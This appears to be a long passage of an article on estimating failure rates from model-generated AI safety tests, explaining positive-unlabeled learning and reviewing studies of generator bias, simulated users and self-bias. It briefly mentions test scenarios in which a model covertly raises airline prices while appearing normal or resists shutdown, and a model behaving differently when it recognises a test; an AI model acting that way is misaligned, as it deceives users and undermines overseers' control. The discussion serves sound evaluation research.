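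If some rule in the set under consideration separates the classes perfectly, a researcher can learn a good rule without knowing the class prior, by choosing the one that covers every labeled positive and marks the fewest unlabeled cases as positive. Mansouri and Ben-David recover the result that for many sets of rules, even straight lines that divide a plane in two, no number of positives is enough without unlabeled cases. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) studies learning from positives alone, which is the position of a developer without real conversations.

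### The main class-prior estimators

Most methods estimate the maximum described above. They differ in how they compare two distributions when the data are limited and each case has many features.

- Partial matching scales the distribution of labeled positives until it fits the whole population as closely as possible, and later versions penalise any scale at which the positives would exceed the population.
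- TIcE uses a decision tree to search for the subgroup with the largest share of labeled cases, and takes a cautious version of that share as its estimate of *c*.
- Methods based on ROC curves look for the classifier with the smallest ratio between the share of the population it flags and the share of labeled positives it flags.
- AlphaMax tries a range of class priors and chooses the largest one that still fits the data well.
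- KM1 and KM2, from *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016), look for a function that responds to positives and not to negatives, so they don't have to model the whole of either distribution.
- DEDPUL trains a classifier on labeled and unlabeled cases, estimates the distribution of its scores in each group, and repeatedly adjusts the class prior to fit them.
- SuMPE, by Zhu and colleagues, uses outside knowledge to discard some of the unlabeled cases that are likely to be negative, runs another estimator on the rest and rescales the result.

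Bekker and Davis report a comparison on 11 datasets in which KM2 and TIcE were the most accurate when SCAR held. KM2 was so slow that the researchers could run it only on small subsets of the data. Bekker and Davis say that which method works best in practice is an open question, because most comparisons use artificial PU data made under ideal conditions.

### What goes wrong when the generator has favourites

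The generator in the invented example did not write a fair sample. It wrote 90% direct requests, 10% drifting conversations and none with tools. If harmless conversations never resemble the generated ones, the developer finds that direct requests make up 0.6% of the log and drifting conversations 0.3%. The estimate of the class prior is then

min(0.6%/0.9, 0.3%/0.1) = min(0.67%, 3%) = 0.67%

The true figure is 1%, so the calculated maximum is a third too low. The calculation assumes that drifting conversations are only a ninth as common as direct requests among the relevant conversations. It therefore counts about 67 of the 300 drifting conversations as relevant and treats the other 233 as harmless, along with all 100 conversations with tools. The data had no sampling error and no lookalikes, so a larger log or a better estimator of the ratio would not help.

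*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) replaces the constant *c* with a labeling probability *e*(*x*) that can differ between positives. Under its "selected at random" (SAR) assumption, this probability depends only on recorded features. If *e*(*x*) is known, each labeled case can be counted as 1/*e*(*x*) positives, because on average it represents itself and 1/*e*(*x*) − 1 unlabeled positives.

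In the town where doctors diagnose 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, the register lists 450 severe cases and 150 mild ones. Dividing each count by its diagnosis rate gives 450/0.9 = 500 severe cases and 150/0.3 = 500 mild ones, so both the total of 1,000 and the mix are right. An official who applied the average rate of 60% to everyone would also get 1,000 patients, but would believe that 750 of them had severe diabetes.

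The same idea works for training a classifier. Each unlabeled case counts as one negative. Each labeled case counts as 1/*e*(*x*) positives and as 1 − 1/*e*(*x*) negatives, which is zero or less. A registered patient with mild diabetes therefore counts as 3.33 positives and −2.33 negatives. The −2.33 cancels out the 2.33 undiagnosed patients who were wrongly counted as healthy because they are unlabeled. Averaged over the possible registers, the weighted error of any classifier equals the error that a fully labeled dataset would give.

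This only works if the probabilities are right. If the official thinks doctors diagnose 20% of mild cases when they diagnose 30%, the estimate of mild cases will be 750 instead of 500. Mistakes matter most where the probability is small, because halving it doubles a weight that is already large. Small probabilities also make the result less stable, since a few labeled cases then represent many people. *PUe* (2026) presents a method from 2023 that normalises the weights to deal with biased labels.

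With two separate samples, each item gets the weight *c*/*e*(*x*), which is 2/3 or 3, as in importance weighting. The weighted items add up to 600 + 300 = 900. The missing 100 are conversations with tools, which have no items to weight because their *e*(*x*) is zero. Scaling the weights up to total 1,000 would hide this gap by using direct requests and drifting conversations to represent the ones with tools.

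Mansouri and Ben-David calculate how many labeled positives are needed to compensate for a source that underrepresents some kinds of positives. They compare each kind's share of the labeled source with its share of all positives, and call the lowest of these ratios *r*. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*r*. If the generator wrote every kind at no less than a tenth of its real share, a developer might need ten times as many items as with a fair sample. When *r* is zero, as it is here, the formula gives no finite number.

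Generators also produce items about situations that never occur in real use, which is a harder problem in theory. Mansouri and Ben-David call it *positive covariate shift*. Even for a very simple set of rules, the number of cases required can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their algorithm divides the space of possible cases into small boxes and discards every labeled positive in a box that contains no unlabeled case. For a safety test, this would mean dropping generated items that resemble nothing in the log. This seems sensible when the log is huge and the features are few. In a modest log, however, an item may have no match only because the situation is rare, and safety tests are often meant to cover rare situations.

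### Where the labelling probabilities come from

PU data alone can't determine the labelling probability, *e*(*x*). *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) shows that the data depend on *e*(*x*) and P(*y* = 1 | *x*) only through their product, which is the probability of seeing a label. Swapping the estimates of the two probabilities would therefore leave the fit unchanged.

Bekker and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the labelling probability depends on fewer features than the class does. A developer might assume, for instance, that the generator's selection of positives depends only on conversation length. They could then divide the items and the log into short and long conversations and apply SCAR methods within each group. Irreducibility or a similar assumption must still hold in each group. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of features,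 so Bekker and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need separate groups. It alternates between estimating which unlabeled cases are positive and estimating the labelling probabilities, until both converge.

This approach depends heavily on the choice of features. In the invented example, length separates direct requests from conversations that drift. But some conversations with tools are short, so they would fall into the same group as the direct requests. SCAR would fail inside that group, and no one could detect the failure from the data.

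Research on biased labels continued in 2026. *A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model* (2026) combines clustering with a logistic model to try to avoid the SCAR assumption. Other methods add information from outside the PU data. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) uses confidence information for a small number of positives. This helps because *e*(*x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *x*)/P(*y* = 1 | *x*), so anyone who knows a case's probability of being positive can calculate its labelling probability.

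*The Label Is Not the Disease* had better information than most studies because its participants took a laboratory test when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed them. The researchers took everyone with a recorded diagnosis or a positive test and fitted the labelling probability, which is the chance that such a person had a recorded diagnosis, to that group. For a model-generated test, the equivalent would be a set of relevant conversations found without using the generator.

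Without any assumption about *e*(*x*), very little can be estimated. In a single sample, the class prior can be as low as P(*s* = 1), if every unlabeled case is negative, or as high as 1, if every unlabeled case is positive. The town's register is consistent with any diabetes rate from 6% to 100%, and so with any recall from 100% down to 6%. A separate list of generated items doesn't provide even the lower limit, because the items may describe situations that never occur in the log.

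### PULSNAR

*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* describes a method for estimating the number of hidden positives when SCAR fails. The method splits the labeled positives into types and assumes SCAR only within each type. The paper uses "selected not at random" for any failure of SCAR, which is broader than Bekker and colleagues' use of the phrase.

PULSNAR trains a classifier to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones, then clusters the labeled positives using the features the classifier relies on most. For each cluster, a companion algorithm called PULSCAR compares the distribution of classifier scores among the labeled cases with the distribution in the whole unlabeled set, and finds the largest share of the unlabeled set that could be positives of that type. It does this by increasing the share until subtracting those positives would leave a negative number of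 other cases at some score. PULSNAR then adds up the shares for all the clusters.

In the main simulation, each dataset had 2,000 labeled positives, 400 from each of five types, and 6,000 unlabeled cases. The hidden positives were unevenly mixed, with the rarest type making up 1/31 of them and the most common 16/31. The share of hidden positives ranged from 1% to 50%, with 40 datasets for each share. PULSNAR always found five or six clusters, and only its estimates were close to the truth at every share. KM1, KM2, TIcE, DEDPUL and PULSCAR were inaccurate for at least some shares. Results were similar on six real datasets with artificially hidden labels, where the methods that assume SCAR usually underestimated the share of hidden positives when it was large.

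PULSNAR is also fast. With 5,000 positives and 100,000 unlabeled cases, it took 14 minutes to produce a full set of estimates, compared with 160 for DEDPUL and 707 for TIcE. The researchers had earlier used it to find self-harm that doctors had not coded in health records. A review of patients' charts confirmed PULSNAR's estimate, while PULSCAR's was too low.

These are good results, but every type of hidden positive in the simulation had 400 labeled examples. The method assumes that each type among the unlabeled positives also appears among the labeled ones, and according to the paper, the estimate will often be too low if one doesn't. In the fraud example, PULSNAR could put direct requests and drifting conversations in separate clusters and estimate them at 0.6% and 0.3% of the log. The total of 0.9% is much closer to the true 1% than the 0.67% from the single mixture. The remaining 0.1%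 is missed because it consists of conversations with tools, which have no cluster.

PULSNAR's estimate can also be too high. Its procedure for choosing the number of clusters always returns more than one, so if the positives are all of one type, it splits them into near-identical groups and counts some hidden positives more than once. Users therefore need to know beforehand whether SCAR holds, and they lose the upper bound that the SCAR version guarantees in theory. An estimate of 0.9% could be too low because of a missing type or too high because of double counting, and the method gives no way to tell which.

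### Choosing between algorithms without negatives

People who train a classifier to find relevant conversations usually choose its algorithm and settings by comparing accuracy on labeled examples of both classes. PU learning has no labeled negatives, but Wang and colleagues found, when they built a benchmark for PU algorithms, that many papers had used them for tuning anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend two substitutes that need only positive and unlabeled examples.

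*Proxy accuracy* is twice the class prior times the share of labeled positives that the classifier gets right, plus the share of the unlabeled sample that it calls negative. If the labeled positives are a fair sample and the unlabeled cases represent the whole population, proxy accuracy equals, on average, the true accuracy plus the class prior. The class prior is the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the highest expected proxy accuracy also has the highest true accuracy. The developer needs to know or estimate the class prior to compute proxy accuracy.

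The *proxy AUC* can rank classifiers without an estimate of the share of positives among the unlabeled cases. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting as half. The proxy replaces the negative with a random unlabeled case. Some unlabeled cases are positives, and a random positive scores higher than one of these half the time on average. This moves every classifier's AUC towards one half by the same proportion, so the ranking of the classifiers stays the same.

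Wang and colleagues compared 17 algorithms on two image datasets and two smaller ones. None was consistently best, and some of the early, simple ones did well. Results depended heavily on how the researchers chose each algorithm's settings. On one CIFAR-10 image task, the Holistic-PU algorithm reached 81.8% accuracy when they chose its settings using the true labels, but 50.2%, about what guessing would achieve, when they used proxy accuracy. Another algorithm, VPU, reached 84.9% with proxy accuracy and 65.7% with proxy AUC, so the proxy has to suit the measure the user cares about.

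The benchmark also includes a simple fix for when an algorithm designed for two independent samples is used on one partly labeled sample, which is to put the labeled positives back among the unlabeled cases during training. On the same task, this raised the accuracy of uPU, a standard method, from 80.2% to 85.9%.

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that a researcher who knows the class prior can also correct ROC and precision-recall curves, which describe how a classifier trades false alarms against missed cases. It extends the correction to data in which some labeled positives are really negative. That would be useful for generated items, since their labels may be unchecked.

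The proofs for proxy accuracy and the proxy AUC assume that the labeled positives are a fair sample, and a biased generator can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose the fraud developer has two classifiers that flag no harmless conversations. Classifier A finds every direct request and nothing else. Classifier B finds 80% of the direct requests and all of the conversations that drift or involve tools. On the generated items, A has a recall of 90% and B has 82%, so A has the higher proxy accuracy even with the correct class prior of 1%. In the log, however, A finds 600 of the 1,000 relevant conversations and B finds 880.

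## Are generated cases a fair sample of the cases that matter?

SCAR is a claim about how a generator behaves, so researchers can test it. It holds if the generator writes each kind of relevant case as often as that kind occurs among relevant cases in real use. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that generators don't do this, but it doesn't establish whether SCAR holds for safety tests. That would require a representative collection of real relevant cases, which developers rarely have.

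### Three faults

A generator can get the proportions of different kinds of cases wrong, usually by writing too many easy or obvious ones. It can also leave out some kinds altogether, or write items that aren't relevant cases.

| Fault | In the fraud example | Can SCAR absorb it? | Can SAR absorb it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proportions | Direct requests are 90% of items but 60% of relevant conversations | No | Yes, if recorded features separate the kinds and the developer knows the labelling probabilities |
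| Missing kind | No items involve tools | No | No, because there is nothing to weight |
| Irrelevant items | A training officer's request for a mock scam email counts as fraud | No | No, someone has to remove such items or estimate their number |

The only incompleteness that SCAR allows for is a fair sample that is smaller than the population.

### Comparisons with real users

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries, measured by the words they contain. With embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

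This is weak evidence against SCAR. Even in a perfectly fair sample, fraud requests would resemble each other more than they resembled questions about recipes. Kaur points out that the real queries represent ordinary use, and that an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking whether one does would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

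The distance between the two benchmarks is more informative. It was 0.014 to 0.022, about the same as their distance from ordinary traffic (0.014 to 0.020). Two fair samples of the same harmful requests should be much closer together. However, the benchmarks may cover somewhat different harms by design, and only one is model-generated. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports that a language model wrote AdvBench's 520 prompts, while HarmBench's creators wrote their own.

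That paper pooled the two with a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, and removed near-duplicates and a few out-of-scope prompts. This cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 360, while all 200 prompts taken from HarmBench remained. Some of the removed AdvBench prompts may have duplicated prompts in another benchmark rather than in AdvBench itself. People also leave out whole kinds of case. None of the three benchmarks covered privacy or suicide and self-harm, so the paper added 30 handwritten prompts on these subjects.

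Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They extracted each user's goals from 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then had 24 language models play users with the same goals. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

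The main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing between two sets of real users with similar goals. It was 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing between real users and those simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding. On coding, Gemini's simulated users rarely wrote the terse, businesslike messages that real users send, and they offered thanks, greetings and farewells far more often.

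Mehri and colleagues use a separate measure for behaviours that the simulator misses. With *P*(*c*) as the share of real users in group *c* and *Q*(*c*) as the share of simulated users, it is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) log[*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*)]

This would be infinite if a group had real users but no simulated ones, so the researchers add a small amount to every group. The adjustment is standard, but it makes behaviour that is missing from the simulated users look rare, and weighting can't correct for missing behaviour.

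The study also gave every simulator a real user's goal, so it measured only differences in behaviour. A generator that also chooses the goals could be further from real use. The tasks were ordinary coding and writing, and the gap might be larger or smaller in conversations where harm could arise.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and seldom frustrated or ambiguous. This created an "easy mode" (the paper's term) in which AI agents succeeded more often than with people. Bloom also uses a model to play the user, so its conversations may well include too many cooperative users, even when the scenario is realistic.

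### Changing the generator

The Bloom experiment on political bias also tested how the generator's settings affect the mix of cases. In the base version, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 100 scenarios. Gupta and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, ran each version three times, and had a model classify the questions.

The generators differed in question type as well as political slant. Claude and Grok 4 mostly generated opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, mostly generated policy questions. When the researchers gave Claude web search and told it to look at the Democratic and Republican parties' websites, its questions became largely neutral and focused on policy. Including one example question from each side made the questions more partisan in both directions. The effect of reasoning is unclear because Gupta and colleagues report in the main text that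 it made no meaningful difference, but report in the appendix that switching it off spread the questions almost evenly across the political spectrum.

At most one of these versions can be a fair sample of the political questions that people ask, and the experiment included no sample of real questions that could show which, if any, is. This is a problem of proportions, which a developer could correct with enough information about real use.

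A gap that all the generators may share is harder to notice than a difference between them. The classification had three types of question (opinion, policy and cultural), and none of the four generators produced many cultural ones. A developer who compared them would see that they differed in slant, but might take the scarcity of cultural questions in all four as a sign that such questions don't matter.

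Missing kinds of cases are easier to find with a complete list, but no such list exists for delusions or fraud. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) tested generators on software tools, where the researchers could list every operation involved in enforcing safety. In the smart-home domain, a generator that relied only on a language model missed 20% of these operations. A generator that used formal logic to choose sequences of operations reached all of them in every domain.

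### How similar are different models' outputs?

A developer could fill many of the gaps by using several generators if each left out different cases, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that answers are often alike, both within one model and between models. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured the similarity between answers with embeddings, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was typically 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen gave the same answer word for word.

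Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers overstate the convergence. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and a rough length, which raises their similarity score even when the ideas differ. They compared pairs of answers from the original study that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

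Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. In the original study's data from 43 models, the share was 90.2%. The other answers were spread over many less common ideas.

Neither study shows how people would answer. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing what people write. SCAR requires a generator to match the target population, which may itself be repetitive. If 90% of real fraud requests used the same approach, 90% of the requests in a fair test would use it too. Measuring the diversity of a generated test therefore can't show whether it is representative unless someone also measures the diversity of the real cases.

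There is a plausible reason to expect models to be more repetitive than people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the repetition to training on human ratings. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to prefer the more typical one. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability that a base model, one without this training, gave it. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, training on such ratings turns the base model's probabilities π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) into

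π\*(*y*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)<sup>γ</sup>, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model. Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

As a simplified example, suppose each kind of fraud conversation is a single possible answer, and the base model writes them in their true proportions of 60% direct requests, 30% drifting conversations and 10% conversations with tools. With γ = 2, the trained model would write 78%, 20% and 2% of these respectively. With γ = 4, conversations with tools would fall to 0.07%, or less than one item in a test of 1,000. The trained model could still write them, but the developer would probably end up with none.

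Models also resemble one another as simulated users. When Mehri and colleagues compared their 24 simulators with each other, 30% of the comparisons showed a divergence below 0.10. Even the closest simulator diverged from real users by about 0.25 on coding. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from real users only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, did worse than Gemma alone.

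### Attempts to widen the range

The 2024 re-examination of Anthropic's 24,500 AI-risk questions also looked for defects and ways to measure diversity. Some model-written answer choices carried notes such as "CORRECT" or "PICK THIS", and some questions appeared more than ten times. Two categories, including power-seeking, had inverted answer keys. Unless the researchers fixed the power-seeking key first, the inversion may explain part of the gap between 25% and 88%. A simple classifier could tell human-written questions from model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 70% after the researchers generated new questions on the topics people had chosen.

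They proposed two measures of diversity based on embeddings. One is the volume of the smallest box that contains all the questions. The other is how evenly the questions vary in different directions:

evenness = −(1/log *d*) Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *d* is the number of directions and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the total variation along direction *i*. Compared with Anthropic's model-written questions, the new set scored 2.9% higher on volume and 1% lower on evenness, on average. The researchers themselves were not confident that these were good measures.

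Later work supports their caution. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure called effective rank, which is based on the same sum as evenness. They tried five prompts meant to produce more original metaphors, on 12 topics and 15 models. Telling the model, in one prompt, that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

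The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the prompts that asked most strongly for originality. These figures count only answers that the labelling model could assign to an idea, and the share it couldn't assign roughly doubled. Asking for originality may therefore improve the proportions, but there is little evidence that it adds missing kinds of ideas.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request. The method aims to recover the range of the base model, which learned from existing text. That range could still differ greatly from what people ask a chatbot, and the stated probabilities are the model's own estimates, so they are weak evidence of what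 real users ask.

Generators also repeat themselves when run many times. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, keep a record of earlier items, reject near-duplicates and discard ideas the model rates as obvious. This should help a generator reach unusual cases, but it also deliberately changes the proportions of the sample, and the obvious requests it removes may be the ones users send most often.

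*Quality-diversity search* is more systematic. The researcher divides possible cases into a grid, for instance by type of attack and length, and the program looks for the most severe failure in each cell. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), the search filled 63% of the grid for one model, compared with 5% for random search, but for another model it filled less than a different method did.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for edits that turn a correct mathematical solution into a wrong one while raising its score from an automated grader. Their grid had five types of edit and five sizes. They explain that a new type of edit would have no cell in the grid, and that two edits in the same cell could mean very different things.

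Shihab and Afrin also simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities. After the search had covered 96% of the cells, the worst failure in the remaining 4% was 62% as severe as the worst in the whole grid. They prove that the share of cells covered doesn't by itself set a limit on how severe the remaining failures can be. A full grid is good evidence that a generator has reached the kinds of case its designer described, but the designer can also leave out kinds of case.

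Newer benchmarks use some of these ideas to generate cases. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, draws each scenario from a classification of risk sources, failure types and real-world harms. People then check the labels of the whole dataset. This should reduce irrelevant or mislabeled items, and it spreads the cases across the categories in the classification. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) choose items for difficulty, novelty, diversity and how well they separate models. Those are sensible goals for a benchmark, but choosing items for difficulty or separation will generally make them less representative of real use.

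Checks against real data remain uncommon. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examined six methods of generating data for AI agents. Only one reported a measure of diversity, and none directly tested whether the generated data had the same distribution as real data. Six methods are too few to represent the field. Still, a developer who hasn't run that test has no basis for assuming SCAR.

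### Cases that nobody could collect

A fair sample is sometimes the wrong goal. In the fraud example, a random sample of 1,000 logged conversations would contain about ten relevant ones, and only one of those would involve tools. Yet the model fails in 40% of relevant conversations with tools, and these failures make up more than half of its total. A developer who generated 300 realistic conversations of this kind would expect about 120 failures.

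Some situations are too dangerous for a developer to wait until they appear in a log, because the harm might already have happened by then. For example, one of Bloom's tests puts a model in charge of a simulated airline system, with secret instructions to raise the prices of certain flights while appearing to work normally. Another tests whether a model will resist being shut down.

Generators can also search for failures that no one has described. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) had a model study another model's right and wrong answers, guess at its weaknesses and write new questions to test each guess. They found hundreds of types of failure, while earlier methods had found fewer than ten. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was more likely to make things up when a question repeated a false claim. Brown and colleagues suggest that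 such searches may uncover rare, severe errors. Their method keeps only the questions the model gets wrong, so it can't show how rare those errors are.

Often the alternative to a generated test is no test. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found none for several ethical and social risks. For such risks, even a badly skewed test can show that a failure is possible.

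SAR can allow for deliberate skew, such as the 300 items with tools, if the developer knows how common such conversations are in actual use. Otherwise, the 120 failures show that the model is unreliable with tools, but not how many users will be affected.

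## How far off are failure rates and model rankings from generated tests?

In the fraud example, the model fails on 19 of the 1,000 generated items, so the developer would report a failure rate of 1.9%. It fails on 76 of the 1,000 relevant conversations from the log, or 7.6%. Even if every generated item is relevant and the judge makes no mistakes, the reported rate is a quarter of the true one because the generator wrote the wrong mix of cases.

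The table breaks down the difference by kind of conversation. The last column is each kind's share of the items minus its share of the relevant conversations, with the result multiplied by that kind's failure rate.

| Kind of conversation | Share of items | Share of relevant conversations | Failure rate | Effect on the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 90% | 60% | 1% | +0.3 points |
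| Drift over many turns | 10% | 30% | 10% | −2.0 points |
| Work through tools | 0% | 10% | 40% | −4.0 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | −5.7 points |

### Correcting the rate

A developer who knows how common each kind is in real use can reweight the results for the two kinds that the generator wrote. The log contains 600 direct requests and 300 drifting conversations, so the corrected rate for these 900 is

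(600 × 1% + 300 × 10%)/900 = 4.0%

This assumes that the model fails on generated items as often as it does in real conversations of the same kind. The developer also has to learn the two-to-one ratio from somewhere other than the test. And the result is imprecise, with a standard error of about one percentage point, nearly all of which comes from having only 100 drifting items.

The 4.0% applies to 90% of the relevant conversations. The other 10% involve tools, and since the developer has no results for them, their failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate is therefore between

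90% × 4.0% + 10% × 0% = 3.6%

and

90% × 4.0% + 10% × 100% = 13.6%

The true rate of 7.6% is in this range. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the model behaves with tools, but the developer must know that conversations with tools make up a tenth of the total. A developer who had never thought of tools would estimate the rate at 4.0%.

The range is ten points wide because conversations with tools, the kind missing from the test, make up 10% of relevant conversations. Another 10,000 direct requests would not narrow it. If the model were tested on fifty realistic conversations with tools, it would fail in about 20 of them, and uncertainty about tools would then add about three points to the range instead of ten.

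### When a test overstates the rate

Many generators are meant to provoke failures, so a generated test can also overstate the failure rate. If the generator had written 300 direct requests, 300 drifting conversations and 400 with tools, the model would have failed 193 times, a reported rate of 19.3%. Reweighting would correct this, because the test includes some items of every kind.

Reweighting would not help if the items were more provocative than real conversations of the same kind. Suppose the imagined users are so persistent that the model fails three times as often with them as with real users. The original test would then produce 57 failures, or 5.7%. After reweighting, the developer would calculate a range of 10.8% to 20.8%, which excludes the true rate. The uncorrected figure would be closer to the true rate, but only because two errors partly cancel out.

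Bloom's scenarios are designed to bring out a behaviour, which probably raises its rate, but other artificial features of a test can lower it. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed less self-preferential bias in scenarios that were unrealistic or that it recognised as tests, and that removing those scenarios raised the rate slightly. Results also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one instructed to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. The two differed by about one point on Bloom's ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points when other models did.

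Developers can at least keep deliberately hard cases apart from ordinary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts.

### Comparing two models

A generated test that can't give a reliable failure rate might still show which of two models is safer. Petri's rankings agree somewhat with rankings from real chats. But a ranking can be trusted only if the test's errors affect the models in roughly the same way. The next table adds a second invented model that is slightly worse than the first at direct requests and drifting conversations, but much better with tools.

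| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, direct requests | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate, drift | 10% | 12% |
| Failure rate, tools | 40% | 5% |
| Rate on the generated test | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Reweighted rate, without tools | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Possible overall range | 3.6% to 13.6% | 4.8% to 14.8% |
| True overall rate | 7.6% | 5.3% |

Model A looks safer both before and after reweighting, but Model B is safer in use. The developer can't tell which is safer because the models' ranges overlap. Without testing tools, the developer could be sure of the order only if the two known kinds put the models more than ten points apart in the overall rate. Few comparisons between leading models would show a gap that large.

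### Models that write their own tests

A generator can also favour particular models, most obviously itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote a text scored the translations of it. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better.

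| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues measure this *self-bias* as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means that the model ranks better on its own test. However, Gemini showed no self-bias on Kurdish.

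To separate the effect of writing a test from the effect of judging it, Xu and colleagues had an independent scoring program rate the translations. Self-bias was then −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When the models also did the judging, it was −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55. They conclude that the two biases compound. But when the models only judged translations of texts written by people, their self-bias was −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, that is a stronger bias than when they both wrote and judged the test. The texts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they leave it unclear how much bias is added by writing the test once a model is already judging itself.

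There is better evidence about why writing the texts has an effect at all. Models seem to avoid writing texts they can't handle. When Gemini had to supply an English translation along with each Bemba text it wrote, the error score for translation quality fell from 8.5 to 2.7. Each model also has its own writing habits, which it may handle better than other models do. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. In one Aymara text, the same word appeared dozens of times in a row, and Gemini still turned it into a sensible English paragraph.

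More varied texts reduced self-bias somewhat. From each model's 200 texts in two of the languages, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most similar with the 50 least similar. With the independent scorer, all three models showed less self-bias on the varied texts, and Claude showed none. When the models judged their own tests, GPT-4.1's self-bias was about the same on both sets.

These translation results may not carry over to safety tests. Many safety tests are in English, where the models write more varied text. With English chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, although GPT-4.1's was −0.21, about the same as with prompts in Bemba. Safety tests are also often written to make the tested model misbehave, rather than to measure how well it does a task. If a model could identify its own weaknesses, it could write a test on which it did worse than its rivals.

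*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied seven generators on maths, language understanding and common sense, which aren't safety tasks either. It measured each model's score relative to the average for a group of reference models, and compared this relative score on the model's own test and on a test written by people. On average, the relative score was higher on the model's own test, and this self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

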